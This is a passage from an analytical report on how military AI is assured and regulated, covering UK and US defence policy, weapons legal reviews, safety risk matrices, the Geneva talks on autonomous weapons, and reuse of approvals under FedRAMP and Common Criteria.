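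Since then, ministers have pushed for faster adoption. In June 2026 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and other leaders signed the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter that promises staff better tools and a new strategic approach. The ministry plans to explore with the UK's AI Security Institute how to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A common test service could compare models quickly and find known weaknesses once for everybody. But it can't by itself show that a model suits a particular platform, since AI can't be expected to work reliably outside the operating context it was designed for, as JSP 936 warns. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) similarly argues that recent British reforms have made procurement faster but don't necessarily deal with what is different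 about AI.

### American principles, strategy and law

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, which state that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable includes having a way to be switched off. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. These cover governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, the product's life from purchase onwards, checking requirements, cooperation with industry and allies, and a skilled workforce. The military services and agencies apply the tenets to their own projects under guidance from the central AI office, but GAO's survey found that some projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

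The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to call for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully behave as people intend. Since a security authorisation can take more than a year, a 30-day schedule is possible only if officials reuse earlier approvals or shorten the checks. Reuse is the safer choice if the new model resembles the old one. But a new version can have different weights and different errors, even on the same approved servers.

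In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including protection against data poisoning and tampering, and to write it into contracts. The act also orders a department-wide team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. These provisions bind the department directly, but suppliers don't have to comply until the requirements appear in their contracts.

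### The US software instruction

The most detailed American rules on reuse cover software in general. They are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction, which is a stronger form of policy than the memo containing the tenets. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on August 31, and it took effect on September 8. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes it as encouraging reuse across the whole department. The instruction applies to every part of the department and to software of any cost. The main exclusion is software funded as research or as an early prototype, until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

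Programmes must look for existing, open-source or commercial software before they write their own. By default, they must also share their code, documentation and interfaces with the rest of the Department of War, subject to security restrictions. The department calls the resulting catalogue of approved development tools, cloud services and reusable components its "enterprise digital arsenal".

Teams must also produce a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. Suppose a drone, a patrol boat and a command post all use the same image-decoding component, and someone discovers a serious flaw in it. With inventories, staff can find all three systems by looking up the component's name and version. Otherwise, three programme offices have to search their own code, and one may not realise it has the component. Staff still have to check whether the flaw affects each system,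 because the boat may never use the part of the component that contains it.

A shared development platform attaches further evidence to the software it builds, such as security scans and a record of where the software came from and how it was built. The official who authorises the next system is to accept this standard evidence instead of repeating the assessment. The evidence must include known weaknesses and remaining risks, so a programme can judge whether a component is good enough for a critical function.

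This saves work, but if the first assessment misses a flaw, the next official may never look for it. The instruction partly guards against this by requiring continuous monitoring and periodic cyber tests by independent government teams. It also lists six risks to consider before using an outside component, including its origin, security record and possible foreign influence. The list omits how many other military systems already depend on the component. A programme office can therefore follow every step and still increase the number of platforms that would fail together.

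The rules on AI-written code are strict by comparison. Developers remain fully accountable for it, must treat it as unverified, and must check it for logical errors and security flaws. A human must review and approve any change that affects safety or security. These checks matter because programs can pass a test and still share a mistake, as the AI-written missile-defence programs did.

Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". This clearly covers a coding assistant, but less clearly a vehicle detector that ships in the finished product. The instruction lists the traceability of "AI-driven components" as a purpose of the record, which supports including the detector. But an office that reads the requirement more narrowly could list the detector in its software inventory and leave out the images used to train it. It would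 then be much harder to trace a poisoned dataset than a flawed image decoder.

For each AI-enabled capability, the responsible organisation must identify the risks of its particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and continuously monitor performance against them afterwards. Because performance must be established for each use, the default of reusing evidence applies mainly to software security. A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select targets autonomously.

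### Europe, NATO and India

The European Union's binding law on AI exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Defence Agency offers governments and developers guidance on trustworthiness but leaves each country to set its own requirements.

In 2021, NATO members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard in late 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence. A common certificate could spare an ally some repeated tests. Under current British rules, however, the relevant RAISO must be satisfied that AI from another country meets British policy before the UK uses it, even if both governments have endorsed the same NATO principles.

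India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It gives developers and evaluators guidelines for building and assessing military AI.

| Document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| UK: JSP 936, Part 1 | Yes, for the ministry's staff, and for suppliers through contracts; projects may adapt requirements if they manage the risk |
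| US: software instruction | Yes, for the whole department; organisations may request exceptions |
| US: 2026 authorisation act | Yes, as law for the department, and for suppliers once it is in their contracts |
| US: principles and tenets | Department policy; the tenets, set out in a memo, may not be binding |
| NATO: principles of responsible use | A political commitment by governments |
| European Defence Agency: trustworthiness guidance | No |
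| India: trustworthy AI framework | Guidelines |

The British, American, NATO and Indian principles all include reliability, but they don't specify the test conditions or what counts as a pass. The documents are therefore less compatible than they look. One country might call a detector reliable if it finds 90% of vehicles in open desert, while another might demand 95% in woodland. An authority can accept another's results only if the two agree on both the test conditions and the pass mark.

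### Building an assurance case for a learned component

An assurance case connects such a principle to evidence. It starts with a claim about a specific use, such as "this detector is safe enough to help an operator search open country in daylight". The people preparing the case break the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test result, an analysis or a record. Reviewers then look for gaps, for example a test run only in summer.

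In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for doing this with machine learning. The developer first defines what the component is for, then builds the argument in five steps.

1. **Requirements.** Safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the model has to achieve. They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness, such as the share of vehicles it must find and the light levels in which it must find them.
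2. **Data.** The developers show that the images suit those requirements. JSP 936 asks for the same four properties as a 2021 paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson: the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including more images of a rare vehicle than its real frequency would justify, so that the model learns to recognise it.
3. **Training.** They record why they chose this type of model and these settings, and show that it has not merely memorised its training images.
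4. **Verification.** A separate team tests the finished model on images that the developers have not used, including difficult ones.
5. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model with its real camera and computer, test the whole system, and plan how to detect errors and unfamiliar conditions in service.

A mistake in an early step can go undetected through all the later ones. The drone boat that capsized its towing vessel would have passed a test of its distance rule, because the fault was in the requirement, which did not account for towing. A developer who finds such a fault has to go back to the first step, correct the requirement, and then check whether the data, training and tests still fit it.

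### One detector on a drone and a truck

Suppose a force has a detector that marks vehicles in colour video. It runs on a drone that searches open country in daylight from about 100 metres up, and an operator looks at every marked vehicle before reporting it. The force now wants to put the detector on an uncrewed supply truck, where it must stop the truck before it hits another vehicle.

The requirements change first. On the drone, a half-second delay hardly matters, because the operator can study the image afterwards. The truck's detector has to recognise obstacles early enough for the truck to stop, and nothing in the drone's approval covers this requirement. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with brakes that slow it at 4 metres per second squared, the truck has a braking distance of 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. If the detector and brakes take half a second to respond, the truck covers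 another 5 metres, so the detector has to recognise an obstacle at least 17.5 metres away. If a slower computer increases the total delay to one second, that distance rises to 22.5 metres.

A second safeguard can also reduce the amount of testing the detector needs. Suppose the authority accepts at most one failure to stop in 10,000 encounters with another vehicle. If the detector is the only safeguard, under the 3/n rule it must get through about 30,000 typical encounters without a failure. If the truck also has a radar that catches 99% of the vehicles the detector misses, the detector may miss one in 100, and about 300 encounters without a miss are enough to support that rate.

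But the testers also have to prove that the radar works in 99% of the cases in which the detector fails, which takes about 300 such cases without a radar failure. If the detector misses one vehicle in 100, collecting those cases takes about 30,000 encounters, the same number as before. The backup reduces the testing only if engineers can recreate the conditions in which the detector fails, such as dusk or thick dust, and concentrate their tests there.

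Much of the drone's image data is of little use for the truck because it shows roofs from above, while the truck's camera captures sides, bumpers and vehicles half hidden behind others. As an example of what accurate training data requires, the Ministry of Defence gives a sensor with the same characteristics as the one in the final system. The radar experiments with SARATR-X showed how much accuracy can drop when only the angle changes, though the drop may be larger or smaller for ordinary cameras.

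If the developers retrain the detector on images taken from the ground, they create a new model, and the drone's test results apply only to the old one. Training on new examples can weaken what a model learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A force that wants the same version on both vehicles must therefore test the new model on the drone again. Alternatively, it could maintain two versions.

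The table assumes that the developers retrain the model and that the truck has a different camera and computer.

| Evidence from the drone | Use for the truck |
|---|---|
| Origin of the original images and checks for tampering | Carries over; the new images need their own checks |
| Security scans and component inventory | Carry over for unchanged software; redo for new drivers and updates |
| Reasons for choosing this type of model | Carry over in part; the truck's speed and computer may rule it out |
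| Test tools and scoring methods | Carry over if they can measure distance and delay |
| Hazards, requirements and operating context | Redo |
| Evidence that the images are relevant and complete | Redo |
| Accuracy, false alerts and resistance to altered inputs | Redo, from the truck's height and angle |
| Tests on the camera and computer | Redo |
| Operator checks and monitoring in service | Redo; nobody confirms each detection before the truck brakes |

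If the developers had left the model unchanged, its training records would carry over in full, but the accuracy tests still would not. Engineers could easily check whether the new chip changes the model's answers by running the same images through both computers and comparing the outputs. However, this would not show whether those answers are right for a truck.

Test failures carry over from one system to another more readily than successes. If the drone's detector misses white vans in low sun, the truck's engineers have good reason to test for the same problem, but they would learn little about performance from the road if it found every van from the air. The drone team's list of errors may therefore be the most useful thing it can share, though it is also what a supplier has least reason to publish.

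Under JSP 936, whoever owns the risk for the truck must have access to this information, including the model's assumptions, known errors and approved operating context, before reusing the model. If the drone belongs to the Royal Air Force and the truck to the Army, the Army's RAISO must also understand and accept the risk. Under the Department of War instruction, an American official could accept the existing security evidence for the unchanged software, but the truck programme would still have to set its own performance benchmarks and meet them before deployment.

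## System-by-system regulation: weapons reviews, safety approvals and treaty talks

A detector that moves from a drone to a truck needs new performance tests. If it moves to a missile, it also needs a new legal judgement, because whether a weapon is lawful depends on what it attacks, where and with what effect. A missile that finds its own targets may be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a harbour full of ferries, even with identical software. States therefore apply many rules to each weapon separately.

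Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Managing Inherent Risk* that the tolerable level of risk also differs between peace and war. They give the example of an air-defence battery near civilian buildings, where debris can fall on people even if the battery works perfectly. Suppose that debris kills one person per 100 firings, and that an attacking missile would kill ten people if it got through. If interceptions always succeed, firing saves more people than it kills as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is a real attack. Most alarms may be real in wartime, but almost none may be in peacetime, when the same battery could do more harm than good.

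### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with international law. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so one check at the end isn't enough. A state that buys a foreign drone must review it even if the manufacturer's government has already done so.

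Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They must consider whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances, which lets them approve a weapon with conditions. If a munition recognises vehicles by their shape, for example, they might approve it for use in open desert but not in towns, where it could misidentify a school bus as a target.

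The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that the duty to review weapons probably binds every state as customary law, though scholars dispute this. No outside body checks the reviews and states don't have to publish them, so two countries can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without either knowing why.

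Article 36 sets no threshold for how much software has to change before a weapon counts as new. Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is no longer enough for machine learning, because a model can change in service. Its users can also change its purpose, as Maven's operators did when they moved it from analysing video to targeting. Assaad and Dorsey think such a shift, which can happen without any change to the code, calls for a new review.

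Repeating every review after every update would be a heavy burden. If ten weapons share a target recogniser that its developer retrains each month, lawyers would have to carry out 120 reviews a year. A state could instead set limits in the first review, such as a maximum error rate on civilian vehicles, and repeat the legal work only if a new version exceeds them in testing. This works only while the test images resemble the places where the force is fighting.

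### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense adds a policy check for autonomous weapons in its Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

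An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The first review can stop a bad idea before the department has spent much on it, and the second can draw on test results.

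Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect a crewed platform or an occupied base from sudden or mass attacks, provided they engage equipment such as missiles and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations, with the same limit on targets
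- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Exempt weapons still need a legal review and testing. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the legal review.

The exemption for defensive weapons assumes that the software recognises its targets correctly. A Patriot battery that guards a base against missiles would probably qualify, but in 2003 Patriot's software mistook two crewed aircraft for missiles. Exempt weapons do not have to go before the officials who would examine the risk of such an error.

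A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs substantially, for instance in its algorithms, targets or surroundings. A retrained model could count as substantially different, but somebody has to decide whether it does. The radar experiments suggest that a change of terrain or viewing angle can matter more than officials might expect from a description of it.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He was replying to Senator Joni Ernst, who argued that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than was foreseen when the directive was written. Ernst said that planned funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, would rise from $225 million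 to $55 billion in one year. Michael cited lessons from the war in Iran and a planned space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He also expected the policy to change more often in future.

There was no sign of a published replacement by late November 2026, so the 2023 version apparently still applied. The definitions are disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating them instead of rewriting them completely.

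A Senate committee has proposed putting the directive's review process into law. Its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, finished on June 10, would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The operational test office would check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. That office has already lost many of its staff, and the department's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses across weapons, although approvals would remain separate.

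### Safety approval under MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers using MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, look for hazards and rate each one by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is over the life of the item. Braun and colleagues point out that the standard concerns mishaps, meaning harm that the designers and operators did not intend. Under this definition, a missile exploding in its launcher is a mishap, but a missile destroying its target is not.

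| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic (such as death) | Critical (such as permanent partial disability) | Marginal (such as lost working days) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
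| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numbers are examples from the standard, and a programme can set others. The programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. Accepting a serious risk needs approval from the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and accepting a high risk needs approval from the service's head of acquisition.

One hazard is that the uncrewed supply truck runs over a soldier on foot. This could kill the soldier, so the severity is catastrophic. Suppose people step into each truck's path 200 times during its life, its detector misses one person in 1,000, and every miss is fatal. Each truck then has about an 18% chance of killing someone, which makes the accident frequent and the risk high.

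The engineers add a radar that catches 99% of the people the detector misses. This cuts the chance of a death over the truck's lifetime to about 0.2%, which still counts as occasional, so the risk stays high. If the force also keeps people off the route, so that only ten step into the truck's path, the chance falls to about 0.01%. The accident then counts as remote and the risk as serious. The risk would drop to medium only if the chance were below one in a million. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that would require about three million truck lifetimes without a death.

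For software, the standard replaces the probability of failure with the degree of control that the software has over the hazard, because engineers can rarely estimate that probability from past data. Degree of control and severity together set one of five levels of rigour, of which level 1 is the most demanding. The table applies the scheme to one detector, assuming in each case that an error could contribute to a death.

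| Use of the detector | Degree of control | Rigour required |
|---|---|---|
| It alone decides when the truck brakes | Autonomous | Level 1: analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| An independent radar has time to brake if it fails | Semi-autonomous | Level 1 |
| It marks vehicles for a drone operator, who need not act on them to prevent an accident | Influential | Level 3: analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |

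A learned detector fits this scheme poorly, because an engineer can inspect all its code without finding out whether it will recognise a soldier in dust. If a programme doesn't complete the work for level 1, the standard treats the software's contribution as a high risk. The programme must then either ask a senior official to accept that risk or persuade reviewers to accept other evidence, such as checks on the training data. An assurance case can organise such evidence, but the matrix doesn't specify how much of it is equivalent to inspecting the code.

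The degree of control also depends on whether the backup is independent. If the truck's backup shares the detector's blind spots, the engineers have put the detector in too lenient a category. The mistake would not change the truck's level, because a possible death requires level 1 in either category. But if the hazard could cause only a critical injury, the mistake would lower the requirement from level 1 to level 2.

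Rating each hazard separately also hides risks that several platforms share. If ten programmes each accept a serious risk from the same detector, ten officials may sign off without any of them considering what happens if it fails in all ten in the same week. Braun and colleagues distinguish the risk of one event from aggregated risk, which can cover several systems. An authority needs both figures, because the aggregate alone can also mislead. Braun and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's warning that a good overall record can conceal unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions.

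According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, the department has begun to reuse some of these decisions for counter-drone weapons, and the services are no longer to repeat a safety review if neither the system nor its use has changed.

### Treaty talks in Geneva

An American directive or safety standard doesn't bind other countries. Most treaty supporters have therefore looked to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

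An expert group met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The group agreed on its final text on September 4, 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the text describes the weapons, confirms that the law of war applies, and covers human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. The text leaves open whether the instrument should be binding.

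Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. It wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin at once, to provide legal clarity and prevent countries from interpreting the law differently. Austria proposed the negotiations with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Weapons reviews give some support to Austria's concern about differing interpretations, since each state conducts its own and there is no common test for autonomy.

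The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under these rules, a force could probably still use an autonomous gun against incoming missiles, but not a drone that hunts for soldiers.

The United States favours something closer to guidelines because it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Israel also thinks existing law is enough, according to a second Reuters report, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts the need for human control but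 wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Several other developers of AI weapons, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian article relaying The Guardian.

The review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 weakened during the final night. "Protocol" became "instrument", but at about two in the morning the text still called for negotiations on prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, after Russian objections, delegates had deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

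On November 21 the conference adopted a two-year mandate to develop an instrument by consensus. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement remained open, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

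Accounts differ on how much the United States was responsible for the outcome. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had sought consensus. The disagreement matters little for the mandate, because either country can still veto a binding protocol in 2028.

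Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, Anews reports. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.

### Decision-support systems

Critics object that rules defined by weapon type don't cover decision-support systems built on the same models as the weapons. Directive 3000.09 excludes software that isn't part of a weapon system, and the talks in Geneva concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. If a person approves each strike, a model that proposes the targets can fall outside both.

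Requiring senior review for autonomous munitions but not for decision-support tools can leave out the system that causes more wrong strikes. Suppose a force launches 50 autonomous munitions in a year, and each has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong target. The force can expect two or three wrong strikes that year. A decision-support tool built on the same model proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and 5% of them are wrong. If human reviewers catch four out of five of those errors, ten wrong strikes still go ahead that day.

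The boundary also gives developers a way around the stricter rules. If they add a button for an operator to approve each target, the weapon becomes semi-autonomous. The button is a safeguard if the operator has enough time and evidence to reject a target, but it adds little safety if the operator has two seconds and sees only the machine's label.

The objection is less convincing for Article 36, which covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so a state could review a targeting tool under it. But Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle pass such a review. They see the main problem as how commanders use these systems, and how many targets the systems produce and how fast. A commander could still demand 1,000 targets a day from a tool that a review before deployment had approved for 50.

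Other rules still apply. Commanders must verify targets and take precautions to spare civilians whatever software they use, and common rules such as Britain's JSP 936 cover planning aids as well as weapons. Negotiators could also close part of the gap by defining their rules by function. The expert group's 2026 draft did this by requiring a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike, but the American and Russian delegations had the requirement removed, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. Leaving it out was therefore a political choice, and a later text could restore it.

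Supporters of weapon-specific rules reply that these can ban uses that no technical assurance could justify. An assurance case shows that a system does what its developers claim, but not whether it should be used for that purpose. For example, the convention's 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, which would be more objectionable if they were more reliable. The Senate committee's draft similarly prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, even if the system passes its tests.

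This reply supports the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people better than its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Unpredictability is partly a technical problem, so better evidence about a weapon's behaviour could take it out of the banned category. The ban on targeting people rests largely on the belief that a machine should not decide whom to kill, and a lower error rate would not address that objection. The ban also has a practical basis, because a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, but a weapon that recognises uniforms perfectly could still shoot him.

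Russia claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, which is an argument against even this ban. If a machine made fewer fatal mistakes than frightened soldiers do, prohibiting it could lead to more deaths. Tests could help show how often each makes mistakes in particular conditions, but not whether fewer deaths would justify letting a machine decide whether to kill. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a software update could allow a supervised drone to find and attack people on its own without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

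## Comparisons: what happens when approvals and components are reused

GAO's audits, the laboratory experiments and the accident reports do not directly compare shared assurance with system-by-system regulation for military AI. A direct comparison would follow two groups of similar programmes, one under each approach, and count the flaws that reached troops. In a related study, Lugo and Davis traced two imaginary programmes, one for an AI system and one for ordinary software, through the US Department of Defense's planning rules and judged at each step whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. Since neither programme existed, there were no flaws or delays to count. The case for either approach therefore rests on analogies with other fields and on partial evidence, such as how often agencies reuse each other's approvals.

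### What a fair comparison would measure

The most direct measure is the share of existing flaws that an approach finds. This share is hard to observe because nobody can count the flaws that everyone missed. Researchers can estimate it by planting known flaws in a copy of the system. If evaluators find 40 of 50 planted flaws, their true detection rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

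Time to repair should run until engineers have corrected the last affected system. If they correct nine platforms in a week and the tenth in a year, an enemy has a year to use the flaw.

Cost and delay include the evaluation, preparing for it and the time that troops spend without the equipment. Coverage is the share of systems in use that have gone through the process. It matters because a rigorous evaluation achieves little if programme offices avoid it. The last criterion is fit to the operating context, or how closely the test conditions match those in which a force will use each system.

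Reusing an approval nearly always saves money and time, so a study that measured only cost and delay would make reuse look better even if reuse let more flaws through.

### One evaluation or ten

Suppose ten systems share a component with a serious flaw, and an evaluation finds the flaw 80% of the time. If one shared evaluation serves all ten systems, it has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, in which case all ten keep it. Otherwise, engineers correct all ten. On average, two systems stay flawed.

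If each programme runs its own evaluation and doesn't share the result, each system still has a 20% chance of keeping the flaw. On average, two of the ten systems again keep it, although the ten evaluations cost about ten times as much. The extra spending protects against the worst outcome, in which all ten systems keep the flaw. If the evaluations are independent, that happens in only about one in ten million cases, though at least one system keeps the flaw in 89% of cases.

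Pooling the findings also improves the average. Once one evaluator finds the flaw and warns the others, engineers can correct every system, so the flaw remains only if all ten evaluators miss it. If the evaluations are independent, the chance of this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But the chance returns to 20% if all ten evaluators run the same tests, because they then miss the same flaws.

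Real evaluations fall somewhere in between. The middle column of the table assumes that half of the misses come from a blind spot that every evaluator shares, and that the rest are independent.

| Evaluations with pooled findings | Independent | Half of the misses shared | Identical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 20% |

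When evaluations share a blind spot, the second brings nearly all of the benefit and the last seven add almost nothing. An authority should then pay for a different kind of search instead of more similar evaluations.

Pooling also needs someone to pass on the findings. GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies, none of which systematically collected lessons from those purchases. Hiring several evaluators helps less if they all rely on one contractor's test environment, as Meta and Google did.

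### Cloud approvals reused across US agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets US agencies reuse security approvals for cloud services. The White House budget office set it up in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) quotes GSA's description of the approach, "do once, use many times". A provider installs a standard set of security controls, and an outside assessor tests them. At the time of GAO's review, either a sponsoring agency or a joint board that included the Department of Defense authorised the service. Other agencies could reuse the evidence, but each had to check that the service used the standard controls and issue its own authorisation.

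Agencies have increasingly used the programme. An earlier GAO review found that authorisations rose by 137% between 2017 and 2019, and the 2024 report found a further rise of about 60% by April 2023. Together, these figures imply an almost fourfold increase in six years.

Approval has also become faster. GSA estimated that it took about five weeks, compared with an average of more than a year in 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). GSA (2025) counted 114 authorisations in fiscal year 2025 by July, more than double the previous year's total. Only four services had come through 20x, a new and more automated route, so the older route accounts for nearly all the increase. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x would open more widely in August 2026 while the older route continued.

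Coverage is weaker. In the earlier review, 15 of 24 agencies reported that they did not always use FedRAMP, although the budget office required it. The four agencies that GAO examined closely in that review had also not fully carried out key parts of the process. In the 2024 report, nine agencies were using cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation. The fall from 15 to nine looks like progress, if the two surveys asked about the same thing.

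The financial savings from reuse are unknown. GAO found little data on the actual costs of authorisation. In its questionnaires from six agencies and 13 providers, estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because agencies and providers calculated it differently.

Many approvals may never be reused. Of 12 products that appeared together in FedRAMP's online marketplace in May 2026, one had 43 reuses and the other 11 had none. They were not a random sample, and some may have been new. In July, FedRAMP stopped showing reuse counts to the public, so outsiders can no longer easily check how often agencies reuse each other's approvals.

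GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, shows how a doubtful approval can spread. In late 2024 the government's reviewers wrote that missing security documents left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", according to ProPublica. FedRAMP authorised the product anyway. *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's finding that the authorisation came with "a kind of 'buyer beware' notice" to other agencies and helped Microsoft expand its government business.

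The reviewers' doubts show that an approval can provide less assurance than it seems to, though they do not prove that GCC High is insecure. The notice was useful because the next agency could learn from it how limited the assurance was. ProPublica also points to a conflict of interest, because providers choose and pay the firms that assess them. A defence authority that reused evidence from suppliers' own assessors would have the same problem.

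FedRAMP's figures measure speed, use and coverage, but not whether agencies that reused an approval had fewer break-ins than those that did their own checks. The analogy is also closest for the parts of a weapon that resemble office software such as email, which does much the same job in every agency.

### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard that lets countries reuse one another's security evaluations. A licensed laboratory tests a product, such as a firewall or a smart-card chip, against written requirements, and a national authority certifies the result. About 30 countries recognise these certificates, up to an agreed level of scrutiny.

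The scale has seven levels. Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they lowered the general limit to level 2 and recognised higher levels only for products tested against jointly written requirements. They wanted comparable results that another laboratory could reproduce. After 16 years of cooperation, they still hesitated to rely on one another's deeper evaluations, which depend more on the evaluators' judgement. Military AI tests also involve a good deal of judgement, and the allies who would share them have much less practice at doing so.

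A certificate covers only the threats that its requirements describe. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. Its requirements assumed well-managed users who were not hostile, and excluded determined, well-funded attackers. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a network service of Windows 2000 and Windows XP. A buyer who read only "level 4" could easily have expected more protection than the certificate covered.

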